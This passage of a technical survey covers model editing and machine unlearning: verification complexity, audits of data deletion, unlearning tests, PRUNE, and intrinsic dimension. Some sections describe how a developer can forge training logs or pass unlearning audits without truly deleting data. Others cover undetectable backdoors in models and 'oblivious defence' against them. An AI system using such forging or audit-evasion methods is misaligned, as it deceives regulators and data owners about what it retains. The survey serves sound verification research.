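A company that offers its model only over the internet might argue that suppression is enough, because its users can't retrain the model, round its weights or read its hidden states. If the model never gives the unwanted answer, the information still in its weights does no harm, and a method that takes little compute and leaves other abilities alone is better than one that removes the information completely but takes far more compute.

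Accepting suppression is reasonable for capability unlearning, but only if the suppression holds for every prompt. The paraphrase tests by Yang and Yeung suggest that it often doesn't. *K-Bench* adds that the standard benchmarks test only the model's direct answers, while an agent can also reveal information in its reasoning, its search results or the commands it sends to other programs. The survey on cyber defence reports that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety fine-tuning, since both mainly obscure knowledge. A company content with suppression therefore has little reason to prefer unlearning to training the model to refuse, perhaps with a filter on its outputs. Unlearning can also degrade the answers to harmless questions, because words from the forget set may come to act as triggers.

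The company can also bring suppressed knowledge back accidentally when it fine-tunes the model for a new product or rounds the weights to save memory, so it would have to repeat its tests after every such change. The reply no longer applies if the company lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes the weights, or if somebody steals them.

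## Can anyone check that an edit or a removal has worked?

Changing a model and checking the change are separate problems, and often different people have to solve them. A developer may delete data and still be unable to prove it to a regulator or the person who asked for the deletion, because they may see only the model's answers. We can in principle check an edit by looking at the model's outputs, since an edit is supposed to change them, but outputs may not reveal whether data unlearning has made the model independent of certain examples.

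### Proving that an edit holds everywhere in a region

We can test an edited network on a list of inputs by running it. But generality and locality concern whole regions of inputs, and a sample can miss the exceptions. A proof has to show that no input in the region produces a bad output, where linear constraints describe both the region and the bad outputs. To check locality this way, we can combine the old and new networks into one that outputs the difference between their results, then ask whether that difference can exceed some tolerance.

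Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the result but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guess a violating input and check it by running the network. However, inputs are real numbers, and they didn't show that a violating input can always be written with a polynomial number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU neurons are on, as in exact repair, and then solve the linear program that remains. The problem is therefore also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLU neurons, since m neurons give at most 2^m linear programs. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also gives the missing bound on the number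 of digits.

The hardness half of the proof translates 3-SAT into a network, and it needs a component that accepts only input values close to 0 or 1. The component that Katz and colleagues built accepts everything between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replace it with two ReLU neurons that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues later repaired this half in a slightly different way. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output.

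Proving that an edit has no violations is therefore coNP-complete, and a similar check is what makes global circuit queries so hard.

Verification programs can still succeed on particular networks. Some save time by allowing the answer "don't know". Bound-propagation tools such as CROWN calculate a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. The simplest version of the method calculates that relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never on together. This version could prove that the sum stays below 2.5, but it would return "don't know" for 1.5.

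Exact verification works mainly on small networks. Sälzer and Lange wrote in 2021 that every known algorithm scaled poorly to the large networks typical of real applications, and circuit experiments by Hadad and colleagues suggest this was still true in 2026. Language models are also harder to verify because nobody knows how to write "every question unrelated to the Space Needle" as a list of linear constraints.

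### Why the final weights can't show what a model was trained on

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it was trained on a particular example, because training on other data could have produced the same weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, and each training step moves it towards the average of a batch of two numbers. The batches {2, 8} and {4, 6} both average 5, so they produce the same step. If somebody asks the developer to delete the 2, the developer can keep the model and claim that this step used 4 and 6.

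Keeping a log of training doesn't solve the problem. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer records the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it, and an auditor repeats the steps to check that the results match. Its designers wanted to stop thieves from claiming a stolen model as their own. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent the whole log. But a developer who wants to avoid unlearning already has a genuine log and only needs to replace the batches that contain the deleted example, which Thudi and colleagues call forging.

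They prove that forging gets easier as batches grow. If all the data come from the same distribution, the average gradients of large batches cluster around the same value, so a replacement batch is likely to give nearly the same step. In an experiment with a small digit classifier, they sampled many batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose step was closest to the original. With large batches, the recorded weights differed by about 10⁻⁶ from those recomputed with the replacements. When all the replacements had to come from a set of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

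Forgery is possible partly because swapping one image for another barely changes a training step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 1,000, each image contributes only a hundred-thousandth of its gradient to the step. An auditor has to tolerate some error because different hardware gives slightly different results, but Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter auditor might catch their forgeries.

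Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't be defined by comparing weights, and that this invalidates every existing approximate method. That seems too strong for the (ε, δ) certificates described earlier, which compare the models that two procedures are likely to produce. Honest retraining chooses its batches without looking at the deleted example, while a forger chooses batches to imitate the example's effect. The two procedures can therefore still differ under the certificates' definition, but an auditor who has only the weights can't tell which one the developer used. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but also want a check that the developer ran the certified method.

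### Passing an audit without unlearning

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways of auditing developers who say they have retrained from scratch. In backdoor verification, people who supply data include some marked examples with wrong labels, ask for their deletion, and test whether the model still gives the wrong labels. In reproducing verification, the developer hands over a log of the retraining, and secure hardware or cryptographic proofs can ensure that each recorded step is exactly right.

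Zhang and colleagues give a method that passes both. The developer retrains on the retain set, but replaces each deleted example that a batch would have included with the nearest retained example that has the same label. The log is then accurate and contains no deleted data.

For example, suppose a model stores the average of 1, 2, 8 and 9, which is 5. Honest retraining without the 9 gives 3.67. If the developer instead uses the 8 twice, the average is 4.75, much closer to the original. This method still takes a full retraining run, so the developer mainly gains a model that performs more like the original. A variant that takes less compute forges the log from the original training steps, but it passes only some forms of reproducing verification.

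It is debatable how much of the deleted data such a model retains, since training never used the 9 itself. But the 9 determined which example to use twice, so honest retraining would have produced a different model. An auditor could presumably prevent this by setting the batch order after the deletion request arrives, because the trick depends on choosing the batches. Thudi and colleagues also mention restricting the data order as a possible extension.

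### Testing without a retrained model

An honest developer also needs to know whether unlearning worked, usually without a retrained model for comparison. Yang and Yeung, whose paraphrase tests appeared in the previous section, looked for a test that needs only the model from before it learned the facts. For each fact the model was meant to forget, they measure how much the loss on new phrasings has changed from that earlier model. They do the same for invented facts of the same kind that the model was never taught. If, by this measure, the model finds the first group significantly easier to predict than the second, it fails the test.

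In a validation on models with known histories, the test rejected the model that had undergone no unlearning in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained model in 44. The cases covered nine small language models, with five runs each.

The test needs enough untaught facts. With four forgotten facts and four untaught ones, there are 70 ways to rank the two groups, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 1 time in 70. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 candidate models at once, which required a probability of at most 1 in 400, so the test could never have rejected anything, however much a model remembered. With 16 untaught facts instead of four, there are 4,845 rankings, which is enough. Adding untaught facts doesn't require more training, because the model only has to be tested on them.

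Passing the test is weak evidence of removal. Only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, within the variation between retraining runs. Yang and Yeung also built a model that keeps all its knowledge but lowers by a fixed amount the score of each answer it was meant to forget. It passed all their output tests in 12 of the 45 cases, even though these included a comparison with the retrained model. A short round of relearning would have shown that it still had the knowledge.

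They then tried to certify models as properly unlearned, which again required the retrained model as a reference. Their original thresholds were so strict that the retrained model met all of them in only one case. After they adjusted the thresholds to the retrained model's results, 38 of 820 candidates qualified, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of those 38 candidates, 29 came from the model family whose retraining runs varied most. When they applied the strictest tolerance to every family, only four candidates remained.

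On TOFU, the test rejected every candidate. A model retrained without some of the invented authors can still partly guess the answers about them from the style of the rest, so its loss on those answers is between 0.5 and 2, compared with about 8 on entirely new questions. No reasonable amount of forgetting would make the two losses similar.

Yang and Yeung prove a more general limit. Suppose the retained data imply a forgotten fact in one case but not in another, and everything the tester can measure is the same in both. A model retrained on the retained data would learn the fact only in the first case, so no rule based on those measurements can choose a correctly unlearned model in both. The obstacle is missing information, as it was for forget-only unlearning. The theorem covers only testers limited to certain measurements of the outputs, so it doesn't rule out methods that inspect the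 weights or use information about how the developer trained the model.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes replacing the comparison with a statistical test of independence. It states a theorem that passing this test while keeping lost performance within a limit implies approximate unlearning. This criterion may be easier to audit, but it also applies to the model's outputs and doesn't show what remains in its weights.

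### Guaranteeing a wrong answer

Another approach is to define success as a change that an outsider can see. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) guarantee that the network's prediction on a deleted example changes. They use the patches from REASSURE, the repair method that adds neurons, to make the network predict a chosen wrong label in the linear region around the deleted example.

Their theorem is that the method always changes the prediction on the deleted example and leaves the outputs on all other training examples the same. The second part needs some assumption about the data, since an exact duplicate of the deleted example would get the new label too. For larger requests, the method groups similar examples, reuses one correction within a group where it works, and stops once it has changed a chosen share of the predictions.

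The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost after deleting 300 random training images.

| Network | Method | Lost on the deleted images | Lost on test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | Retraining | 1.33 | −0.19 |
| Handwritten digits | PRUNE | 98.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Retraining | 9.67 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | PRUNE | 89.83 | 3.01 |

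Li and colleagues present the large drop in accuracy on deleted images as an advantage, because an auditor can see it by querying the model. But the comparison with retraining shows that PRUNE isn't data unlearning in the usual sense. A network that never saw a particular 7 still recognises it, because it has learned from all the other 7s. A network that gets that 7 wrong is therefore further from the retraining target than the unedited network is.

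The wrong answers may reveal which examples people asked to delete. Li and colleagues report that a standard attack for identifying training data flagged at most 5% of the deleted examples after PRUNE, compared with 78% to 84% after retraining. But that attack wasn't designed for PRUNE. An attacker who knew about PRUNE could look for images that the network misclassifies while classifying very similar ones correctly.

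The patch also leaves the original weights in place, so anyone who has them can remove the patch and recover the old network exactly. A slightly altered copy of a deleted image may also fall outside the patched region and get its old label back. The certificate therefore proves only that the network no longer gives its old answer to certain exact inputs, and doesn't show what the network still stores. PRUNE doesn't always save much time either, since deleting 300 digits took 83% as long as training the network.

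### Removing a behaviour without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours in a model are impossible to detect efficiently. But removing a behaviour doesn't always require detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes compute clean answers from a suspect model without learning whether it was tampered with.

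Suppose the right output for x is 2x, and a model trained by somebody else is correct almost everywhere but returns 100 at x = 5. To find the answer at 5, a user can query the model at two random points, say 6 and 8, get 12 and 16, and extend the line through these points back to 5, which gives 10. Occasionally the model will also be wrong at a random point, so the user repeats the procedure and takes the median. The user never relies on the model's answer at 5, so tampering with that answer doesn't change the result.

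When there are n inputs instead of one, the user picks two random points on a line with the input of interest. Each point on its own must follow the same distribution as ordinary inputs, because the model is known to be accurate only on average over that distribution. Querying points close to the input, as some defences against small perturbations do, would be unsafe because an attacker could corrupt the whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing average accuracy.

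The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. However, the method magnifies small errors by a factor of about n. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces this factor to about n^0.9, which is still about 63 for n = 100.

Another version outputs an entire clean model. It applies to functions of n bits that are sums of a few parities, each with a substantial weight. (A parity indicates whether an odd number of certain bits are set.) If the suspect model is accurate on average, its outputs reveal every parity with a large weight, so an algorithm can list these parities by querying the model. The user then re-estimates their weights from trusted examples. The clean model is almost independent of how the attacker built the suspect one.

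These guarantees require three things:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The true labels must be close to a function of a suitable kind, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a sum of a few heavy parities.
- The user must know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The linear method assumes that they are uniform over a bounded convex region, and the parity method that all strings of bits are equally likely.

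The requirement on the labels is the hardest to meet. Labels that follow a shallow decision tree meet it, for example, but nobody has shown that the right answers to questions in English are close to any function that would qualify. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

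## Why do methods succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case?

Exact repair, circuit-finding and neuron alignment are all NP-hard, yet programs edit and merge real networks in seconds or hours. Four explanations are possible, and several may be true at once. Trained networks may be easier than those used in the hardness proofs, there may be so many solutions that one is easy to find, the methods may solve an easier problem, or the networks may belong to a restricted class with a fast exact algorithm.

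### Are trained networks easier than hand-built ones?

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the networks in the hardness proofs, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against trained networks being easier. They want researchers to describe precisely any helpful structure in trained networks, so that algorithms can use it and come with guarantees.

SAT illustrates how structure can make a problem easier. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, note that modern solvers need exponential time on random formulas but solve many formulas from industry, including some that engineers used to check parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. One explanation is the size of a formula's smallest "backdoor", a set of variables whose values, once fixed, let a fast algorithm solve the rest of the formula. Many practical formulas have very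 small backdoors, while in random formulas the smallest backdoor usually grows in proportion to the number of variables.

Exact repair of a single layer can have something like a backdoor too. Suppose an edit may change each weight into a layer by at most 0.01, and the absolute values of the layer's inputs add up to 50. The edit can then move each neuron's weighted sum by at most 0.5. A neuron whose sum is 3 will stay on under any such edit, so only neurons with sums between −0.5 and 0.5 might switch on or off. Bound propagation gives similar limits for later layers. If m neurons might switch, counted over all samples, we can find the smallest edit by solving at most 2^m linear programs. For m = 20 that is about a million, however many other neurons there are.

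In the network that encodes 3-SAT, every clause adds a neuron in doubt. A small edit that corrects one input of a trained network may leave only a few neurons in doubt. But with 200 samples and 1,000 neurons, m is 2,000 even if only 1% of the neurons are in doubt on each sample. Backdoors of this kind could explain why exact repair of a few errors is feasible, but not why other methods work for thousands of edits.

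Problems that are far from random can also be hard. Pigeonhole formulas, which encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon in each, are extremely regular, but SAT solvers can still be very slow on them unless they use special techniques for symmetry. The fact that trained networks are far from random therefore doesn't by itself explain why methods succeed on them.

### Counting weights and constraints

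Locate-then-edit methods have a simpler advantage, which is that a large matrix has many more weights than an edit has requirements. If the matrix has n columns, every key has n entries, so at most n keys can be linearly independent. As with the edits to output weights described earlier, solving linear equations gives a matrix that sends linearly independent keys to any chosen values. A matrix with 16,000 columns can therefore meet up to 16,000 such requirements exactly.

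Keys that must keep their old values reduce this capacity. If these keys span r of the n dimensions, an update has to be zero on that whole span, which leaves n − r dimensions for new facts. With n = 16,000 and r = 15,000, at most 1,000 independent edits fit. If earlier edits also have to stay exact, each one uses up another dimension.

AlphaEdit's 100,000 preserved facts may leave no free dimensions, so it also uses directions in which the preserved keys have only small components. It weakens after about 5,000 edits, which is consistent with a shortage of free directions, though badly chosen targets could have the same effect.

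The count shows that an exact update exists, but that update can still badly distort other outputs. Suppose we want to preserve the output for the key (1, 0) and change the output for (1, 0.01) by a correction c. An exact update exists because the two keys are linearly independent, but it must map (0, 1) to 100c. The output for an unrelated key such as (0.6, 0.8) then changes by 80c.

### How few numbers does fine-tuning need?

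The count above applies to a single matrix with known targets. For whole networks, researchers have measured how much freedom a change needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ are the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random projection and z is a list of d numbers. They trained only z and looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. This d is their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension. The table gives their results for two tasks that ask whether two texts mean the same, using a version of the method that can also rescale each layer.

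| Model | MRPC (sentences) | QQP (questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These models have roughly a hundred million weights or more. The figures are upper bounds, because Aghajanyan and colleagues consider the exact dimension intractable to compute. The 90% threshold is also lenient. If a fully fine-tuned model answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly, the threshold is 81%, and always giving the more common answer scores at least 50%.

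A low intrinsic dimension suggests that good solutions are plentiful. In three-dimensional space, a random line will usually miss another line but hit a plane. Similarly, a random 207-dimensional slice through hundreds of millions of dimensions will usually miss the set of good solutions unless that set extends in nearly all of those dimensions. Pretraining seems to help make good solutions plentiful. As Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of the six tasks they measured kept falling.

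More recently, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to mathematics by training a handful of numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into changes throughout the network. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own solutions and receives a reward for right answers. The average score on six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning. (Their headline result is 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It is harder to interpret, because they give the starting score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table.)

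Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes the model learn irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas a reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes (208 bits), so they probably bring out an ability the model already has. They couldn't store 10,000 arbitrary new facts, which would take about 100,000 bits if each fact is one of 1,000 possible answers.

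Other evidence suggests that larger changes are sometimes useful. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that LoRA did substantially worse than full fine-tuning on GSM8K and programming tasks, and that full fine-tuning made changes of 10 to 100 times higher rank. That doesn't prove high rank is necessary, since full fine-tuning has no reason to keep the rank low. A task's intrinsic dimension can also depend on how the training data present the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures this dimension by the size of the LoRA matrices a model needs, and finds that good worked reasoning lowers it.

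For editing and unlearning, the main gap in this evidence is that it doesn't test locality. The experiments count a solution as good if the model does well on the task, whatever happens to its other abilities. Requiring those abilities to stay the same would rule out many solutions. A search over just a few numbers can also be slow. Trying every combination of ten values for 13 numbers would take 10^13 runs, so search methods still need useful feedback from each attempt. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) studies such searches with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try.

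### Solving an easier problem

Practical methods also avoid much of the difficulty of the exact problems. They look for an adequate change instead of the smallest one, much as circuit-finding programs look for quasi-minimal circuits, and they test the change on a sample of inputs instead of all of them.

Estimating how often an edit breaks the network by testing random inputs is easier than proving that it never does, which is a coNP problem. If an edit breaks one input in 1,000, the chance that 5,000 random tests all miss the damage is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the network's size. But if the edit breaks one input in a billion, the same tests will almost certainly miss it, and they show little about kinds of input that weren't sampled.

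The theory of LoRA has a similar limitation. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) proves that, if the rank is high enough, some adapter turns a given network exactly into a given target network, but not that training will find it. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, prove that the smallest gradient over T steps is at most a constant times 1/log T. A small gradient means only that tiny changes to the adapter hardly affect the loss, so better adapters may exist. The guaranteed rate is also very slow. If the bound were exactly 1/log T, it would take about 22,000 steps to reach 0.1 and about 485 million to reach 0.05.

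This explanation fits the failures well, since edits succeed on the questions used to make them and often fail on the consequences of the edited fact, which the methods never checked. But it is incomplete, because finding even an adequate answer can be NP-hard, as in the 3-SAT network. ROME's search for a target value is easier in practice probably because it can adjust thousands of numbers and only has to make one answer likely, so many target values would work.

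### Special cases with fast algorithms

*Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) gives an algorithm for a restricted version of training. The inputs come from a normal distribution, and an unknown ReLU network computes the labels. The learner must output a network that makes nearly the same predictions as the unknown one.

If the first weight matrix has rank k, the labels depend on only k directions in the input space, even when each input has many more entries. The algorithm first finds those directions, then searches through networks that use only them. Suppose the label is relu(x₁). Among examples with large labels, x₁ is unusually large, but the other entries look like ordinary noise. The algorithm can detect that x₁ matters by comparing the spread of these inputs with the normal spread. In general, it has to repeat a version of this step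 to find all k directions.

The running time is quadratic in the number of inputs but exponential in quantities such as the number of hidden neurons S. Even when the weights are small, which is a favourable case, the exponent includes a term proportional to kS³, which is 10,000 for k = S = 10 if we ignore the constant. The result shows how much the worst-case examples matter, since training on arbitrary examples is NP-complete even for two hidden threshold neurons. But it can't explain why ordinary methods succeed, because a broad family of gradient-based algorithms provably can't match it, as Chen and colleagues point out. It also concerns learning from examples, not changing a trained network.

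Hu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Limits of Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) Fine-Tuning for Transformer Models*, study how long it takes to compute one LoRA gradient on a text of L tokens. Direct computation takes time proportional to L², which is on the order of 10^12 steps for a million tokens. If the largest entries of certain products of inputs and weights grow more slowly than √(log L), an algorithm can approximate the gradient in almost linear time. If they may grow even slightly faster than √(log L), no algorithm can approximate it in time L^(2−δ) for any fixed δ > 0. This lower bound assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that no SAT algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment.

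The analysis covers a single attention head whose width grows no faster than log L. When L is a million, its natural logarithm is about 14, while real models have widths in the thousands. Each training step takes polynomial time on both sides of the threshold, so the result concerns how much computation a step requires, not whether training finds a good adapter.

### How rarely can a fast heuristic fail?

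The success of heuristics has theoretical limits. Hemaspaandra and Williams consider deterministic polynomial-time algorithms that sometimes give wrong answers to an NP-hard yes/no problem, and count the inputs of n bits on which they err. Even a small number of errors would have consequences that researchers consider very unlikely:

- If the number of errors is at most polynomial in n, then P = NP.
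- If it is at most quasi-polynomial, such as n^(log n), every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm.
- If it is below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0 once n is large enough, the polynomial hierarchy collapses. (The hierarchy is the series of classes that includes NP and Σp2.)

Adolfi and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that people often underestimate the limits of heuristics. But these limits matter much less for trained networks than they seem to. Some NP-complete problems have heuristics that err on at most 2^√n of the n-bit inputs. For n = 1,000, that is about 3 billion errors among 10^301 possible inputs, so someone picking inputs at random would almost certainly never see one.

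Someone editing a network needs to know how often a method fails on the networks people train and the changes they ask for. These are a tiny part of all possible inputs, and worst-case hardness theorems don't show whether the method's errors fall in that part. *Average-Case Complexity*, a 2006 monograph by Bogdanov and Trevisan, measures a heuristic by its probability of error under a given distribution of inputs. To apply this measure to editing, researchers would have to describe the distribution of trained networks well enough to prove things about it.

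### Hardness, poor algorithms and missing information

Failures in practice don't confirm that a problem is hard either. Adolfi and colleagues write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world complexity, but the experiments they cite only show heuristics failing. ROME ruins a model after a few hundred edits, while AlphaEdit handles thousands, so at least part of ROME's failure must come from the method.

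A lack of training data can look like computational difficulty. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proves that no method learning a rank-r change to a d × d matrix from n training examples can guarantee an error below a constant times rd/n. The developer needs twice as many examples to halve this bound, and extra computing time does not lower it.

Experiments on networks of increasing size could help separate the causes. On small networks, researchers can compare a practical method with an exhaustive search on the same data.

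| Cause of failure | Exhaustive search on a small network | What would help on a larger one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardness | Finds a solution | More time, but the amount needed grows explosively |
| Poor algorithm | Finds a solution | A better algorithm with the same data and similar time |
| Missing information | Can't tell which candidate is right | More data |
| Too few free weights | Finds that no solution exists | Editing more layers or adding neurons |

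The most difficult part is telling whether the problem is hard or the algorithm is poor. Researchers would have to measure how the running time of the best exact solvers grows on trained networks and compare it with the growth on hand-built networks of the same size. Even exponential growth would not prove that the problem is hard, because somebody might later find a faster algorithm.

To test for a shortage of free weights, researchers could vary the number of edits and the number of preserved dimensions r separately. If the shortage explains the failures, exact edits should start to fail when their number reaches n − r, regardless of model size.

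Aghajanyan and colleagues compared many pretrained models of different sizes and found that larger ones tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension on MRPC, with the same trend on other datasets. The models also differed in their training, so size may not be the only cause. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. Both results suggest that adequate solutions become more plentiful as models grow, but neither measures how long an exact search takes.

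The circuit experiments by Hadad and colleagues do include search times, but for too few networks to show whether the growth is exponential.
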